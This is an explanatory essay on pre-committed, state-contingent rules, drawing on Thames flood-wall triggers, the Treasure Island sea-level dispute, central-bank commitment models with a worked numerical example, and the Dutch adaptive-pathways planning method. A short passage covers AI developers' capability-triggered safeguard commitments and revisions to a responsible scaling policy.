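# Committing in advance to change course: adaptive pathways, staged approval and capability-triggered rules for AI

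## What does it mean to commit in advance to a change of course?

A state-contingent rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that prescribes different actions for different observed conditions. Flood authorities use such rules to decide when to raise their walls, drug regulators to decide when a medicine must leave the market, and some AI companies to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. These organizations have to act now but expect to learn more later. Rather than wait to decide how they will respond, they write down today what they will do for each thing they might learn. This lets them change course later, but they give up some of their freedom to choose how.

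### The parts of a rule

England's Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from main rivers and the sea, runs Thames Estuary 2100, a programme to protect London and the estuary as sea levels rise. One of the programme's rules concerns the walls downstream of the Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that shuts storm tides out of central London. *An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) sets out a version of the rule in which the walls must be raised by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place, before the extreme water level at Southend-on-Sea passes 5.24 metres above Ordnance Datum, the British reference point for heights. The extreme water level is the level that a flood has a 0.1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year.

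The extreme water level at Southend is the rule's signpost, the quantity monitored to check whether the plan still fits the facts. Floods of that size are too rare for planners to read the level off a gauge, so they have to project it from mean sea level, the tidal range and other factors. Another rule in the same plan has a signpost that anyone can count, the number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year. Above an average of 50 closures a year, the operators can no longer maintain the gates properly, so the walls upstream must be raised by half a metre before that point. The river can then take higher tides, so the gates can stay open more often.

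Raising the walls is the prescribed response, the action that the rule attaches to a trigger. A trigger is the signpost value, or the event, at which the response is due. The Thames rule fixes the heights that the walls must reach but lets the date move. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the current deadline for the first stage downstream is 2040, but worse projections may bring it forward.

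Work on the higher walls has to start before the extreme level reaches 5.24 metres, because the walls must be standing by then. The lead time between the decision and a working wall covers design, permits, funding and construction. For this reason, *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2020) distinguishes three points: a signal that warns of a coming decision, the trigger at which someone must decide, and the threshold by which the new measure has to be in place. On the Thames, the trigger is therefore below 5.24 metres by however much the extreme level will rise during the lead time.

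Lead times are estimates, and they can be badly wrong. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lengthened the time allowed for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A 2040 deadline would require planning to begin between 2025 and 2030, even if construction took no time. The agency wants one of seven options for the barrier chosen by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070, a lead time of thirty years.

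Two more parts of the rule concern people: who reads the signpost and who, if anyone, can stop the response. On the Thames, the Environment Agency reads the signpost. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a review of the indicators every five years and an update of the whole plan every ten. The agency has much less control over the response. According to its *Find your role and responsibilities*, it sets the deadlines for the entire estuary but maintains only 12% of the flood defences, or 39% of their length. Much of the rest falls to councils and private owners of riverside land, a government department supplies funds, and regional committees choose where the flood-defence grant goes. Any of them can delay work on a wall by failing to act. The agency has the power to repair a wall in very poor condition, but no duty to do so.

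The people who monitor a signpost may also have an interest in what it shows. Treasure Island, a flat piece of landfill in San Francisco Bay, is to house some 20,000 people behind a perimeter wall that later generations can raise. According to Inside Climate News' *Promising to Prevent Floods at Treasure Island*, the developers' own engineers prepare the sea-level updates. Their 2021 update set the trigger for raising the wall at one foot of sea-level rise, which they expected by 2043, and concluded that little in the original plan needed to change. The regulator, the San Francisco Bay Conservation and Development Commission, disagreed. In *Revise and Resubmit Reports* (2022), it sent the update back and asked the engineers to consider a rise of 6 feet 11 inches by 2100, a scenario with a 1-in-200 chance. The project's chief engineer replied that official forecasts had already been too high,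 and that the date of the work would move as projections changed. The two sides disagreed mostly about which forecast to believe, and a rule to raise the wall at one foot of rise does not settle that.

### A fixed plan, a state-contingent rule and discretion

The agency could raise the same wall under two different arrangements. A fixed plan might commit it to adding 60 centimetres in 2040, however much the sea has risen by then. Such a plan is easy to budget for and check, and nobody can escape it by disputing a forecast. It guards well against backsliding, but it can't adjust to surprises. If the sea rises faster than expected, the land floods before the wall is raised, and if it rises slowly, the public has paid for concrete decades before it was needed.

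The other arrangement is discretion, the freedom to choose the action when the time comes without being bound by an earlier rule. An agency with full discretion can use everything learned by 2040, including facts that nobody in 2012 would have thought to ask about. But it cannot assure owners, councils and house-buyers of what it will do. In every budget year, something will also be more pressing than a wall against a flood that has not happened, so the agency may keep putting the wall off.

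*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) draws the same distinction using flood relief. A policy of never giving relief is a fixed rule. A rule that pays each victim 10% of the property's pre-flood value is state-contingent, because the payment depends on what happens but its size is settled beforehand. Under discretion, officials decide after each flood what seems right. Buol and Vaughan see some advantages in discretion. If a river that seldom floods destroys the homes of people who had no reason to expect it, officials with discretion can help them, whereas a ban on relief would rule that out. An official with a reputation for keeping promises could also make an exception after a once-in-a-millennium flood without prompting a rush to build by the water.

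A state-contingent rule is meant to give some of both kinds of protection. It allows for the sea rising faster or slower than forecast, and it makes later reluctance harder to act on. The more firmly the rule binds, the harder this becomes.

### Ulysses and the flood plain

Whoever decides later will know more than whoever decides now, so restricting the later decision needs a justification. The usual illustration comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and survive. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs, they tighten the ropes, and they untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

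Ulysses has a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when made is not the one its maker wants to follow later. He wants to sail past the Sirens before he hears their song, but wants to go to them once he hears it. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster lists passion, changes of preference and time inconsistency among the motives for binding oneself. The methods are to remove an option, to add a penalty or delay for choosing it, or to keep oneself from knowing that it exists. The ropes remove an option, and the wax keeps the crew from knowing about one.

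Governments can fall into time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example that economists still use. A government wants a certain flood plain to stay empty. Its best plan is to announce that it will build no dams or levees there, because if people believe the announcement, they will live elsewhere and nobody will need protection. But if people build houses on the plain anyway, protecting them becomes better than letting them flood, so the government builds the levees. People can work this out beforehand, so they ignore the announcement and build, and the government ends up paying for levees to protect houses it did not want there.

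The government in this story acts rationally and keeps the same goals throughout. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the sequence is worse than the original plan. Better forecasts would not help, because Kydland and Prescott already assume that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects. The problem comes from other people's expectations. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honoured the two economists partly for this work, described many policy decisions as subject to this problem.

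It arises as readily when a government has promised to act as when it has promised to hold back. Buol and Vaughan imagine bank supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5% of its assets. When a bank falls below that line, closing it is expensive and leaving it open costs nothing that day. Bankers who expect leniency will let their capital run down, so more banks reach the line than if the threat were credible.

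The analogy with flood walls is imperfect because the sea does not respond to what people expect of a government. The mechanism can work here only through people. Some may buy homes behind a wall because the government has promised to raise it, and others may put off paying their share because they expect the deadline to slip.

### Three grades of binding force

A rule such as "when the sea reaches this level, the walls go up" doesn't specify what happens if the sea reaches that level and nobody acts. State-contingent rules fall into three grades, depending on what happens in that case.

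Under an automatic rule, the response takes effect without a new decision, unless someone acts to stop it. American banking law comes close to this. Since 1991, Buol and Vaughan note, it has required supervisors to respond in set ways once a bank's capital falls below stated ratios. An official still has to carry out the response, but nobody makes a new decision about whether it is due.

A forced decision is a rule that requires a named body to make a decision when a trigger is met or a date arrives, without specifying what the decision must be. For example, the 2016 permit for Treasure Island requires the developers to update their sea-level plan every five years. The developers choose what the update contains, subject to the regulator's objections.

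An advisory plan is a published plan of later steps that nobody is obliged to take. In August 2026 the Port of San Francisco (2026) presented a $17.8 billion scheme for the city's waterfront, which includes a monitoring plan whose findings are meant to trigger later work. Congress has not yet approved the scheme, and its stated role is to inform further planning and design.

The grades differ in who has to act. Opponents of an automatic response must stop it publicly, usually by a vote. Under an advisory plan, supporters must win the argument and find the money again each time a step comes due. When a decision is forced, the body concerned has to respond, but it can still decide that little needs to change, as the Treasure Island engineers did.

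Any of these rules may also contain an escape clause, which lets people set the rule aside under stated conditions or by accepting a stated penalty. Policy writers call all three grades "adaptive", but plans with that label differ most in how strongly they bind. Each case in the later sections is therefore placed on this scale.

### Conditions that nobody listed

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, a question he likes to put to his graduate students. Suppose that Ulysses, tied to the mast, sees a reef that the rowers cannot see and shouts to be untied. The crew have orders to tie him tighter when he does that, and the orders contain no exception for reefs because nobody thought of reefs when he gave them.

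The central difficulty with committing in advance to a change of course is that people writing a state-contingent rule can attach responses only to conditions they thought of. In any other condition, the rule either gives no instruction or, like the order to the crew, gives the wrong one. The Thames planners allow for this by reopening the whole plan every ten years to consider changes in population, habitat and government policy as well as the sea. Such a review restores discretion, and with it the problem that commitment was meant to solve. A future government that has learned something new about the estuary and one that just finds the walls expensive will both ask for a review, and they may give the same reasons.

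AI developers face an acute form of this difficulty. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", an idea he had helped to develop: a developer pledges that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that the model will be delayed if they are not. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The AI company Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on commitments of this kind, including a pledge to pause development if necessary. Anthropic has revised its policy more often than the Thames plan, which is due for revision every ten years. By July 2026, less than three years after the first version, the policy had reached *Responsible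 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

The largest revision, in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky (2026), who was by then on Anthropic's staff and had led the rewriting, welcomed it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if they did not. He had come to think that commitments about AI were harder to get right than he once thought.

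## When does a pre-written rule beat a fixed plan and free judgement?

In Karnofsky's trade-off, a rigid commitment helps only if its writers foresaw the future well enough. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, usually through the example of a central bank that has promised low inflation and later has reasons to break the promise. Their models are small enough to solve exactly, so it is clear which assumption produces which conclusion.

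### Why well-meaning officials still need a rule

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if officials make the best choice in every period, taking as given what people have already done and assuming that later officials will choose in the same way. The government that built levees for the houses on the flood plain was following such a policy. Suppose there are only two periods. The policy of period 2 affects welfare directly, and it also affects what people do in period 1, because they anticipate it. The best plan counts both effects, but officials choosing in period 2 ignore the second because period 1 is over. The consistent policy therefore matches the best plan only if people in period 1 ignore the future policy, or if their reaction to it doesn't affect welfare.

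Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose, for illustration, that the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, λ is 1, and officials minimise the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation. If people expect no inflation, officials do best by choosing 2.5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 2.5%. But people who understand this will expect 2.5% inflation, and the officials' best choice then rises to 3.75%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 5%, where any further surprise inflation would do more harm than the fall in unemployment would do good. Unemployment is then back at 5%. A central bank that could not inflate at all would have had the same unemployment and stable prices.

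The argument covers state-contingent rules as well as fixed ones such as a ban on inflation. Kydland and Prescott note that uncertainty changes little, because each decision can be defined as a function of what people observe. They also tried such rules in simulations of a tax credit for business investment. In each round, the government picks the credit that looks best, firms change their behaviour in response, and economists re-estimate that behaviour before the government picks again. In one run, the first two rounds steadied the economy, but its performance deteriorated after the third and ended up well below what leaving the credit unchanged would have achieved. In another, the swings grew with every round. Whenever the process settled down, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule linking the credit to the state of the economy that did better, usually by a substantial amount.

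The argument works only if people foresee policy at least partly and the rule stays in force. Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress legislate the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, with any change taking effect only after two years. They wanted the rules to be simple enough for anyone to notice a departure and hard to change "in all but emergency situations", but they did not say who would declare an emergency.

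Economists still disagree about how much a central bank gains by committing to a rule. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues used a standard modern model of the economy and found that welfare is much lower under a central bank that cannot commit itself than under inflation targeting. Orphanides (1999) dropped the assumption that stable prices and full employment fundamentally conflict, and let inflation adjust slowly. In that setting, if discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is better only under certain circumstances.

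### What a state-contingent rule saves

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, compared a fixed rule, a state-contingent rule and discretion in one model. Society dislikes both unstable prices and output that strays from full employment. Wage setters aim for output below full employment, and the gap, k, measures the central bank's temptation to inflate. Productivity shocks with variance V also move output, and the bank can offset part of them. If the two goals carry equal weight and the bank controls inflation exactly, the expected losses are as follows.

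| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Discretion | 2k² + V/2 |
| Fixed rule | k² + V |
| State-contingent rule | k² + V/2 |

Discretion doubles the loss from temptation and the fixed rule doubles the loss from shocks, while the state-contingent rule avoids both increases. If the state-contingent rule is unavailable, discretion beats the fixed rule when shocks are large relative to the temptation (V/2 > k²). Eijffinger and Schaling (1995) found a similar pattern for central banks in *Optimal commitment in an open economy*. The best degree of central bank independence rises with the gain from surprise inflation and falls with the variance of productivity shocks.

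The state-contingent rule wins so easily because Flood and Isard first assume that everyone knows how the economy works, can work out afterwards which shocks hit it, and knows how likely each shock was. They then drop these assumptions. A central bank can learn the right response to recurring events and write it down, but it has to respond to rare events before it has enough data to do this. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, economists broadly agreed on how central banks should respond, but nobody could say with much confidence how much of the emergency money to leave in the system once prices had steadied. A more elaborate rule would not solve the problem, because the public could hardly check whether a bank was following a complicated formula that it re-estimated every period.

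In *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (1989), Flood and Isard show that mixing discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify can work better than either complete discretion or rigid obedience to the rule. They also ask what numbers to put into the rule when everyone accepts that the central bank will sometimes set it aside, since the best numbers may differ from those for a rule without exceptions.

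### How much freedom to leave someone who knows more

Officials often know things that outsiders cannot check. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) adds this private information to the inflation problem. In each period, the central bank learns something about the economy that the public does not see. Higher inflation is better for society in some states of the economy, so the public would like the bank to act on its information. But the bank is always tempted to claim that the economy is in such a state. Society may adopt any scheme, including complex ones in which high inflation today leads to stricter treatment of the bank later.

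The best scheme is a cap on inflation. The bank can choose any rate up to the cap but cannot exceed it, whatever its private information. The greater the temptation relative to the value of that information, the less discretion the bank should have. The working-paper version, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), has an example much like the one with 5% unemployment. With no temptation, the bank should have complete discretion. As the temptation grows, the cap comes down and binds more often, until it binds in every state and the bank has no discretion left.

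The result depends on the bank having private information. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Kehoe says that if the Federal Reserve has no special knowledge, society can tell it what to do. When only some of the relevant facts are public, Athey and colleagues would make the cap a state-contingent rule that moves with the public facts and leaves the bank free to use its judgement beneath it. The model also assumes that the bank wants what society wants, apart from the temptation to surprise people. The simple form of the answer depends on a technical condition on how the private information is distributed. Without that condition, the best scheme may also depend on the bank's past reports.

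Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar answer for a person saving for old age. The person decides today which choices to leave open to a later self, who will know how badly the money is needed but will care too little about the future. Nobody else can verify that need. In the model, the later self multiplies the value of future spending by a number β below 1, and a smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend now. The best rule is often to require a minimum level of saving and leave the later self free to save more.

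The extreme cases justify a minimum. A later self who wants to spend somewhat more than usual may have a real need. One who wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify must be giving in to temptation, so ruling out that choice loses nothing. Amador and colleagues show that the best minimum is somewhat higher than is needed to rule out such choices, and that it rises as the temptation grows. They also apply the result to caps on government spending. In their model, as in Athey's, the rule leaves some freedom only because outsiders cannot verify the need. If they could, a contract could fix spending for each level of need, and nobody would have to choose between commitment and flexibility.

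A minimum alone is the best rule only if, roughly, the density of needs does not fall too steeply as need rises. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* later corrected two of the paper's other results. It showed that the best arrangement may include "money burning", a penalty that destroys resources without benefiting anyone, and that this penalty may fall on the person in the greatest need. The penalty helps distinguish real need from temptation, because only someone who gains a lot from leaving the arrangement will accept it.

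These results make the choice of signpost important. Anyone can count the closures of the Thames Barrier, so there is little reason to leave the response to someone's judgement. Where only the decision-maker can see the relevant facts, it works better to limit how far they can go in the direction they are tempted to go. Halac and Yared, who study government budgets, give another reason to allow some discretion, which applies even when the facts are public. A fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock.

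### A rule that can be broken at a price

In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann formalized the emergency exception in a model that Eijffinger and Schaling later built on. A politician appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People set wages, a shock hits output, and the banker chooses a policy. The politician can then accept that policy, or dismiss the banker and choose a different policy, but dismissal carries a penalty that both know beforehand.

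After an ordinary shock, the politician would lose more by dismissing the banker than a different policy would gain. The banker can therefore keep inflation low without fear of dismissal, but also does less to steady output than the public would like. After an extreme shock, the politician would be willing to dismiss the banker. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough to make dismissal not worthwhile. The politician never has to use this escape clause, but having it changes policy in a crisis.

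In Lohmann's model, the best penalty for dismissing the central banker is above zero but limited. With no penalty, the politician would overrule the banker every time, which amounts to discretion. If dismissal were impossible, the banker would remain reluctant to respond even in a catastrophe. The result depends on the politician being unable to lower the penalty after the shock. Otherwise the politician would find a reason to lower it, and the clause would be no more credible than the original promise.

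Under a clause of this kind, policymakers have reason to break the rule only when an emergency is serious enough to justify the penalty. Nobody has to define emergencies beforehand, which makes the clause attractive for events that nobody can list. But if the penalty is high, a government that expects to need the exit may refuse to sign. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the penalty for reneging as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments. In practice, as with the exceptions in some inflation targets and in Anthropic's scaling policy, much of the penalty is embarrassment and lost trust, which nobody can set exactly.

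### An illustration in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A problem has a severity s that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The right action equals s, and the loss is the square of the error. The official in charge knows s exactly but always acts 0.3 too low, even when that makes the action negative.

| Arrangement | Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | always 1/2 | 0.083 |
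| Discretion | s − 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Two-step rule | 1/4 if s is below 1/2, otherwise 3/4 | 0.021 |
| Discretion with a floor | s − 0.3, but never below 0.3 | 0.054 |

The fixed plan's loss is the average of (1/2 − s)² as s runs from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Under discretion the error is always 0.3, so the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Discretion therefore does slightly worse than the fixed plan, even though the official sees s and the plan ignores it.

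The two-step rule is a crude state-contingent rule that splits the range in half and sets the action at the midpoint of each half. Halving the width of a range divides the average squared error by four, so the loss falls from 1/12 to 1/48. Discretion beats the fixed plan if the official's bias is below 0.29, the square root of 1/12, but it beats the two-step rule only if the bias is below 0.14.

The floor is the counterpart of Athey's inflation cap and Amador's minimum saving. It binds whenever s is below 0.6, because the official then wants an action below 0.3. The average loss is 0.6²/12 = 0.03 in those cases and 0.09 in the other 40%, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.054. A floor of 0.3 is best for a bias of 0.3, and the best floor is higher when the bias is larger. Once the bias reaches 1/2, the best floor is also 1/2 and the official never wants to go above it, so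 the rule becomes the fixed plan. This matches Athey's finding that it is best to allow no discretion when the temptation is severe enough.

#### Misreading the signpost

Now suppose that whoever reads the signpost puts s in the wrong half with probability p. The action is then 1/2 away from the middle of the correct half, which adds (1/2)² = 1/4 to the average loss:

expected loss = 1/48 + p/4

This equals the fixed plan's 1/12 when p/4 = 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16, so p = 25%. If misreadings are more common than that, the rule is worse than ignoring the signpost. The floor beats the rule from a much lower misreading rate, about 13%, because only the official has to observe s.

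The formula overstates the harm from honest mistakes, because it makes a misreading equally likely at every severity. Most real mistakes happen near the trigger, where they do little damage. Taking the wrong step adds only 0.05 to the loss at s = 0.45, compared with 0.5 at s = 0.

Suppose the biased official also reads the signpost, as the developers' engineers do at Treasure Island. An official who wants s − 0.3 prefers the action 1/4 to 3/4 whenever s is below 0.8, and so will report "below the midpoint" whenever s is below 0.8. These reports are false in 30% of cases, and each false report adds an average of 0.15 to the loss, so the expected loss rises from 0.021 to 0.066. That is about three times the loss with honest readings, but still less than under the fixed plan or discretion. The bias does less harm than under discretion because the official can choose only between two actions,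 and so can't shift every decision by 0.3.

#### Surprises and an exit

Go back to accurate readings, and suppose that with probability q something happens that the rule's authors never considered. The prescribed action is then badly wrong and loses 1, while an official with discretion still loses only 0.09. The rule's expected loss becomes

(1 − q)/48 + q

Setting this equal to 0.09 gives q × 47/48 = 0.09 − 1/48 = 0.069, so q is about 7%. So a rule that is more than four times as good as discretion in ordinary conditions becomes the worse choice if one case in fourteen is a surprise.

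An escape clause changes this. Let the official set the rule aside at a cost of 0.35. In ordinary conditions, the prescribed action is never more than 0.55 from the one the official wants. The gap is that large at s = 0, for example, where the rule prescribes 0.25 and the official wants −0.3. By the official's own reckoning, then, breaking the rule gains at most 0.55² = 0.30, which is less than it costs. In a surprise the official pays 0.35 and then loses the usual 0.09, a total of 0.44 where the bare rule would have lost 1. The expected loss is now

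(1 − q)/48 + 0.44q

which reaches 0.09 at a q of about 16.5%. The clause more than doubles the frequency of surprises at which the rule is still worth having.

The penalty for breaking the rule has to be larger than the gain from giving in to temptation on an ordinary day and smaller than the damage from following the rule in a disaster. If the penalty were only 0.10, the official would break the rule in 47% of ordinary cases. The ordinary loss would then be about 0.099, which is worse than having no rule, because the official would keep incurring the penalty.

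The clause also protects against underestimating how bad a surprise can be. If a surprise under the bare rule led to a loss of 10 instead of 1, discretion would be better once q passed 0.7%. With the clause, that threshold stays at 16.5%, because the official leaves the rule and loses 0.44 in either case.

### Where the illustration is too simple

The example models the temptation as a fixed bias of 0.3. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, officials have no bias, and the damage comes from people anticipating what officials will do. The example leaves out this damage because nobody in it anticipates anything. It also assumes that each action takes effect immediately. With a long lead time, the signpost would have to forecast s, and misreadings would be more common.

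The calculation counts the 0.35 cost of the exit as a pure loss, as it would be if the cost were damaged trust, which benefits nobody. If it were a fine paid to the public, society as a whole would lose only 0.09 in a surprise, and the rule with its clause would beat discretion however often surprises came. But a fine big enough to deter a large organisation may be difficult to collect.

The example probably makes discretion look too good in a surprise, because it assumes that the official recognises the event at once and handles it as well as any ordinary case. If an official with discretion would lose 0.5 in a surprise, the bare rule would remain the better choice up to a q of about 12%. A tempted official may also see surprises that are not there, which is a reason to attach a penalty to claiming one rather than simply accept the official's word.

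The weakest assumption is that q is known. Nobody has a record of how often unforeseen events occur, whereas a central bank can count past recessions. Suppose two people agree on every other number, but one puts q at 3% and the other at 12%. The first will want the bare rule and the second will want discretion, and neither can produce data to persuade the other. But both estimates are below 16.5%, so both people should prefer the rule with the escape clause to discretion, and adding the clause can therefore settle some disputes of this kind even when people still disagree about q.

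The value of q also changes as a rule ages. If each year brings a 2% chance that some development makes the rule permanently obsolete, the chance that this has already happened passes 7%, the limit for the bare rule, in the fourth year. It passes 16.5%, the limit for the rule with the escape clause, in the ninth. At 10% a year, the bare rule would pass its limit in the first year and the rule with the clause in the second.

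## How do dynamic adaptive policy pathways work?

People who plan dikes and reservoirs seldom know how likely each shock is, so they cannot calculate which rule is best. They expect the climate to change but cannot agree on probabilities for how far or how fast, a situation they call deep uncertainty. They also need more than one response, since a wall that is high enough today may need raising in forty years and replacing in eighty. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning a sequence of responses. A pathway is a chain of actions in which each new action starts when the one before it can no longer meet the objective.

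### Asking when a policy fails

Planners traditionally design plans around a forecast. When the Dutch national weather institute published new climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to revise regulations and plans based on the old ones. According to *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), the pathways method grew out of a wish for plans that depend less on any particular set of scenarios.

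Planners first ask under what conditions the present policy would fail. They call these conditions the policy's adaptation tipping point. For example, a dike might keep the water out until the sea has risen by one metre. Planners then use scenarios to estimate when the policy will reach its tipping point. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the dike will last 200 years, and at 20 millimetres a year it will last 50. A new forecast changes this estimate but not the one-metre limit.

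An adaptation tipping point is the point at which some indicator misses a target, even if nothing in nature changes abruptly. It therefore depends on who sets the target and how strict they are. The 2013 paper tested the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The present policy seemed likely to last about 30 years. Newer model runs suggested that this estimate assumed a very strict standard, a water shortage only once in a hundred years. If the country accepted a shortage once in ten years, the same policy would last about 50 years. Haasnoot and colleagues also observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy has failed.

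### Two older methods

One source of the method is adaptive policymaking, which Walker, Rahman and Cave set out in 2001. Planners write a single basic plan and list the ways it could fail. They act at once against the likely failures, hedge against the uncertain ones, and choose signposts to monitor. When a signpost reaches its trigger, they may defend the plan, correct it or seize an opportunity. If the plan's assumptions clearly no longer hold, they reassess the whole plan. An earlier version, RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), also combined signposts and triggers with limits beyond which the policy should be reassessed. But adaptive policymaking gives little guidance on the order in which to act, or on whether to guard against a danger now or wait and watch for it.

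The other source, adaptation pathways, deals with the order of actions. In *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012), analysts estimate when each possible action would stop working, called its sell-by date, and draw all the sensible sequences on one map. The map does not show which route a government should take or what it should monitor on the way. The 2013 method keeps the map and adds the signposts, triggers and contingency plans of adaptive policymaking.

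### Seven steps on an invented river

The 2013 paper sets out ten steps, which Haasnoot and others later condensed to seven. The 2012 study gives a good example of how pathways work, using the Waas, a fictitious river based on the Dutch Waal. In dry spells, the Waas becomes too shallow for the cargo ships that use it.

In step 1, planners describe the system, define success and list the main uncertainties. Over the previous 25 years, ships had been unable to use the Waas for an average of 29 days a year. The target is less than 2% of the year, or about 7 days, and a policy fails if it misses the target four years in a row. The main uncertainty is the climate, so the analysts used three scenarios: no climate change, moderate change, and severe change in which summer rainfall drops by 19%. They generated ten random hundred-year weather sequences for each scenario, giving 30 futures. They needed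 several sequences per scenario because rainfall varies so much from year to year that a run of dry summers can occur without climate change.

Step 2 is to test the present policy against these futures. A fast, simplified computer model converts rainfall into river flow, flow into water depth, and depth into the share of the year in which ships of a given size can sail. With the present fleet of 6,000-ton ships, the policy fails in the fourth year under all three scenarios.

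In step 3, planners list other actions and find the tipping point of each.

| Action | How long it meets the target | Cost over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ships (3,000 tons) | about 5 years | €40 million |
| Small-scale dredging | 94 years on average, 81 in the severe scenario | up to €0.02 million |
| Large-scale dredging | 100 years in every future | about €0.2 million |
| Small ships (300 tons) | 100 years in every future | €40 million |

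The dredging costs look far too low for a century of work on a real river. But even if they were a hundred times higher, small-scale dredging would still be the cheapest option and large-scale dredging the next cheapest.

Step 4 is to combine the actions into pathways and evaluate them. Planners usually draw the pathways like a metro map. Each action is a horizontal line, which planners follow from left to right as time passes or conditions change, and they can't go back. A vertical bar, called a terminal station, marks the tipping point where an action stops meeting the target. A circle marks a transfer station, where planners can switch to another action. Dashed lines show actions that work only in some scenarios. The map can have a separate time axis for each scenario, so the same terminal station might fall in 2060 if the climate changes fast and in 2090 if it changes slowly.

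A terminal station with no transfer is a dead end. All the routes that planners keep on the map meet the target, so planners choose among them using a scorecard of costs and side effects.

The Waas map shows four alternatives to the failing policy. Switching to medium ships makes little sense because the shipping companies would pay for a new fleet and then need another change almost at once. Small ships or large-scale dredging would solve the problem for the whole century, but small ships require a large investment at the start, and large-scale dredging would exceed what is needed for decades. Small-scale dredging works for the full century in the 20 futures with no or moderate climate change. In the other ten, it fails after 77 to 86 years, and planners can then switch to any of the other actions at no extra cost.

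Step 5 is to write the plan, which calls for small-scale dredging now and leaves three later options open: large-scale dredging, small ships, or medium ships combined with continued small-scale dredging. The plan also includes cheap measures to keep these options available, such as finding places to put the dredged soil. If monitoring later suggests that small-scale dredging will fail, the government can require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones. Step 6 is to start the dredging and set up the monitoring, and step 7 is to track low flows and change course when a trigger is reached.

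The Waas is an easy case because the best first action is also the cheapest, lasts at least 75 years, and costs nothing to abandon. The method is more useful when the cheap action stops working soon or makes the next one harder.

### Lock-in and the cost of switching

Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice leaves few affordable options for later. For example, as the sea rises, the Dutch can let the IJsselmeer lake rise with it and build higher dikes, so that surplus water still drains into the sea by gravity. Alternatively, they can keep the lake at its present level and pump the water out. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water, so a decision about floods also settles part of the policy on drought.

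According to Haasnoot and colleagues, the government doesn't need to raise the lake much before 2080, but it can cheaply preserve the option. It can restrict building on land that a higher lake would flood. When a sluice is due for replacement, engineers can build one that works at several water levels.

Switching can also be possible but expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high wall costs €25 million now. A low wall costs €10 million, but replacing it later costs €30 million, including demolition. At a discount rate of 3% a year, building low first costs about €19 million in today's money if the low wall lasts 40 years, and about €29 million if it lasts only 15. At a discount rate of 1%, the total is about €30 million even if the low wall lasts 40 years. If the sea never reaches the low wall's limit, the total is just €10 million. So starting small is not always cheaper, and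 whether it is depends on the date of a tipping point that nobody can predict well. Haasnoot and colleagues point to such transfer costs as a way to show the price of lock-in.

### Working back from the tipping point

As on the Thames, the trigger must come at least the lead time before the tipping point, and a signal should come before the trigger. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) calls the trigger a "decision node", the last moment when a decision can still produce a working measure in time.

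The dike that works until the sea has risen by one metre might take 20 years to replace. If the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 20 centimetres during the work, so the trigger to start replacing it should be at 80 centimetres. If the rise then speeds up to 15 millimetres a year, the trigger should move down to 70 centimetres. An authority that still waits for 80 centimetres will have only about 13 years left, and the new dike will be almost seven years late.

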